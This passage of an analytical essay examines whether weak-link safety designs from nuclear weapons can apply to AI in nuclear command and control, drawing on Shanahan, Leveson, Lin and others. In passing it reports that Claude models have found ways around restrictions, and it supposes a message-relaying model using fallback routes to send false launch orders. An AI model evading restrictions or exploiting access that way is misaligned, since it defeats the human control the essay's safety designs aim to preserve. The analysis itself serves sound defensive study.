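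### How much AI the system contains

Sources disagree about AI's current role in NC3. Participants in the 2025 workshop said that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The participants and Shanahan may mean different things by AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say that missile-warning systems use rule-based AI, which follows set instructions, whereas Shanahan writes mostly about newer systems such as language models and agents. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that by June 2026 nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although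 some work continued, including on cybersecurity.

The two models below are therefore hypothetical.

### A model that passes on orders

Suppose a model routes messages between a command post and missile crews and forwards the orders. The harm to prevent is an order the president never gave. The barrier is a separate check that blocks any order without a valid code.

The model's ability to send messages has to fail before the check does. For example, the crews' equipment could accept only messages signed with a key stored beside the model. If fire at the command post destroyed the key before it damaged the check, the equipment would reject any false order the model then sent. Permanent shutdown would be safe in this case, as it is for a warhead.

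Something else would then have to carry the real orders. Hays lists the existing fallbacks, including airborne command posts, ground stations hardened against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and plans for communicating when normal links are damaged. The model would have to be necessary for a false order but unnecessary for a real one, a requirement that weapon designers don't have. It must also have no access to the fallback routes, or it could use them to send a false order after losing its key. Anthropic's Claude models have already found ways around restrictions in other settings.

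Staff at the command post need to know at once that the model has stopped, so that they can switch to a fallback. The crews need to know too, so that they don't mistake the silence for a sign of an attack. With a regular "still working" signal, both groups would know when the model had stopped, but not why.

The model might also stop between two messages. In Leveson's missile-defence example, a launcher could stay enabled because the command to disable it arrived too early. The launcher would also stay enabled if a model forwarded the command to enable it and failed before forwarding the command to disable it. To make shutdown safe, engineers would have to design the launcher to return to its safe state when messages stop, for instance by making each enabling command expire after a minute unless someone renews it.

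### A model that interprets warning data

US missile warning relies on infrared satellites and radar. Software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators check the result. Suppose a trained model combines all this data and gives leaders an estimated probability that an attack is under way.

This model could raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Shutting it down prevents false alarms but guarantees that it will miss any real attack. A designer cannot make it lose the ability to raise false alarms before it loses the ability to raise true ones, because these are the same ability applied to different data.

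In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that combined the data from all the warning sensors would almost certainly have interpreted the tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake. A weak link would not have helped, since the computer was neither overheating nor damaged and the data looked normal.

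At most, a designer could make the model's conclusion disappear while the sensor data still reach the operators. The operators would then take over with the older software, but they would need time. Suppose leaders have ten minutes to decide, and operators need five minutes to assess the data. If the model shuts down after three minutes and the operators start only then, leaders have two minutes left. If the operators had worked alongside the model from the start, leaders would have five. Participants in the 2025 workshop also worried that people who rely on automation may lose their skills and panic when it fails.

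Operators and leaders both have to know when the model's conclusion is missing, because an empty screen could look like a report of no attack. An old warning that stays on the screen may be worse. Leveson reports that the software in the missile-defence analysis could mark a possible threat as inactive after a period without radar data, but operators could switch off this and similar rules. Old threats would then stay active indefinitely, and one mistaken command could enable a launcher when nothing was coming. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see. If so, they may not notice when the AI stops working.

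A warhead's weak link must fail permanently, but permanent failure would be a drawback in a warning model, because operators who had found and fixed the cause of a false alarm might need the model back within minutes.

### Keeping AI out

Leveson would exclude AI from NC3. She argues that only the most rigorous engineering belongs there, which rules out "unassurable technologies like AI", and that designers should use hardware instead of software wherever they can assure the hardware better. She does not expect trustworthy AI in the foreseeable future, even with new methods of analysis. She thinks people mostly propose AI because it is exciting, when a simpler system would do.

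Her rule is hard to apply to systems that already depend on software, and she concedes that avoiding software in critical functions "will not be possible going forward". Andrew Fishberg points out in *On the Horizon* (2025), a collection of papers from the think tank CSIS, that the definition of AI in US law would include a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to data. By that definition, AI has been part of nuclear warning since early in the Cold War. Long argues that an AI false alarm is probably a modest risk compared with a false alarm from the existing semi-automated system, though he gives no figures.

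Leveson could reply that what matters is whether engineers can assure a system, whatever people call it. Mishra and Reiner report that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Fishberg similarly calls for a taboo on AI that nobody can verify, but notes that proofs of correct behaviour are becoming possible for some kinds of AI.

Even under a strict ban, AI could influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3. Shanahan gives the example of an intelligence assessment that is written with the help of a language model and might feed into nuclear planning without any mention of the model. He wants officials to disclose such use whenever an assessment supports nuclear options. Leaders would then know which conclusions to check, though disclosure would not remove the model's errors.

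### Adding fail-safe features

Weaver suggests that command systems could borrow more from weapon safety. He proposes more fail-safe features to reduce false positives, as long as they do not hamper the sending and checking of legitimate messages. He also wants weapon safety designers to coordinate with those who manage command and control, so that neither group's precautions undermine the other's.

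The condition about legitimate messages is hard to meet, which is the "Always/Never" problem again. If an order must pass three independent checks, and each wrongly blocks one real order in a hundred, about 3 per cent of real orders will fail to arrive. A second independent route with the same checks would cut that to about 0.09 per cent, but it would also give a false order a second chance to get through.

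Existing practice partly supports Weaver's proposal. Most US weapons have electronic locks called permissive action links, which crews can open only with authorised codes. Hays says their designers slowed the process to leave time for human oversight, so the military already accepts some delay in exchange for control. But these locks block an unauthorised action while the rest of the system keeps working, so they are more like strong links than weak ones. Weaver's proposal is also easier to defend for the model that passes on orders than for the one that interprets warnings, because a warning system that suppresses false positives may also suppress a real warning.

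### A limit on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, for example less than one in ten million a year. They model this on the regulation of nuclear power, where the US regulator set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan would let each country choose its own technology if it could show that the whole system stayed within the limit. They argue that a country cannot show this by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in the decision.

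They suggest calculating the risk with an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose a model invents threat data once in ten years, other systems miss the error one time in a hundred, and operators then miss it one time in a hundred. If missing it always led to a launch, the risk would be

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

That is a hundred times the proposed limit. If operators trust the model so much that they miss half the errors that reach them, the risk rises to one in 2,000 a year. (These figures are also invented.) As with two strong links in the same fire, the risk depends on how likely the last safeguard is to fail when the others already have.

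Fishberg doubts that anyone can meaningfully estimate how often such rare disasters happen. He cites an estimate that proving a self-driving car is a thousand times safer than a human driver would take a billion hours of driving data, or more than 110,000 years. Any change to the car would mean starting again. It would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that such launches happen less than once in ten million years.

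An event tree avoids that wait by combining larger probabilities that are each easier to test. Saltini and Pan admit that such methods are weak at assessing human and organisational failures, which matter a great deal here. They also accept that the risk may prove impossible to quantify, or too high even at its lowest achievable level, but argue that the attempt would still have shown that promises of human control are not enough. That argument is a good reason to do the research, though it does little to justify relying on the resulting number.

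Walske's limit for weapons proved useful because engineers found materials whose behaviour they could predict. AI developers have found nothing comparable. Walske also set his limit per accident, so engineers could not meet it by assuming that accidents were rare, whereas an analyst could meet a yearly limit on launches by assuming that models seldom report nonexistent threats.

Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on such limits. Lin thinks no agreement to restrict AI in nuclear systems could be verified, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running. A rival's risk calculation would be at least as hard to check.

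### Managed use

Lin and the Federation of American Scientists would allow some uses of AI and restrict others. Lin considers a use less risky if it meets one or more of these conditions:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Businesses already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can compare the output with known facts.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
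- People can limit the worst effects of a failure by means that do not depend on the AI.

Predicting when parts will need replacing meets most of these conditions. The warning model does badly on the first and third, although designers could meet the fifth by keeping the older software and trained operators. Hays similarly calls for "graceful degradation, not brittle optimization", meaning that one failure should not bring down the whole system.

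The workshop participants knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging such proposals. The Federation of American Scientists recommended creating them and, before adopting AI, checking whether a simpler change would bring the same benefit with less risk. AI might give leaders more time to decide, for instance, but so might a change in doctrine. The federation's 2026 report adds that AI should have no authority to launch and that government should test people and models together. It also recommends "firebreaks", which would stop a support tool from taking on riskier work without a new review. Its separate memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

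Reviewing uses of AI one at a time can miss their combined effects. Shanahan warns that small errors could spread and grow through connected systems, and that people under stress might trust the results too readily. A final human decision may not stop this. Lin describes an automated chain from sensors to a confident recommendation, where the leader who approves the recommendation is in the loop but has no other information to judge it by. Advisers to NTI, a group that works on nuclear risks, raised a similar concern, saying that human involvement may be necessary but insufficient when AI makes the underlying information unreliable (NTI, 2025).

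Lin's condition that people can manage without the AI addresses this only if they keep that ability. Operators may forget how to work alone even if the system was designed to be separable. The Federation of American Scientists recommends maintaining human skills through training, and regular exercises with the model switched off would show whether the training had worked. Lin also says his conditions have no common scale. An official who wanted to approve a risky use could therefore point to the conditions it met and play down the rest.

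### A weak link for AI in nuclear command

None of these authors sets out a weak-link design for AI in NC3. One may exist elsewhere, especially since much of the work on NC3 is secret. Lin comes closest when he discusses a hypothetical AI that launches missiles, which he does not recommend. He says it would pose less risk if people could detect an accidental launch and disable the missile without relying on the AI. That is an active safety feature, because someone has to notice the mistake and get a signal to the missile in time. It would also require new hardware on the land-based missiles that Hays says cannot be disabled after launch.

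Engineers could start with key erasure, triggered by heat or tampering, for the model that passes on orders. But an unusual message that led the model to send a false order would not trigger the erasure, and current self-destructive models respond only to harmful fine-tuning. The only protection against that kind of error would be the separate check that blocks orders without a valid code, which works like a strong link.
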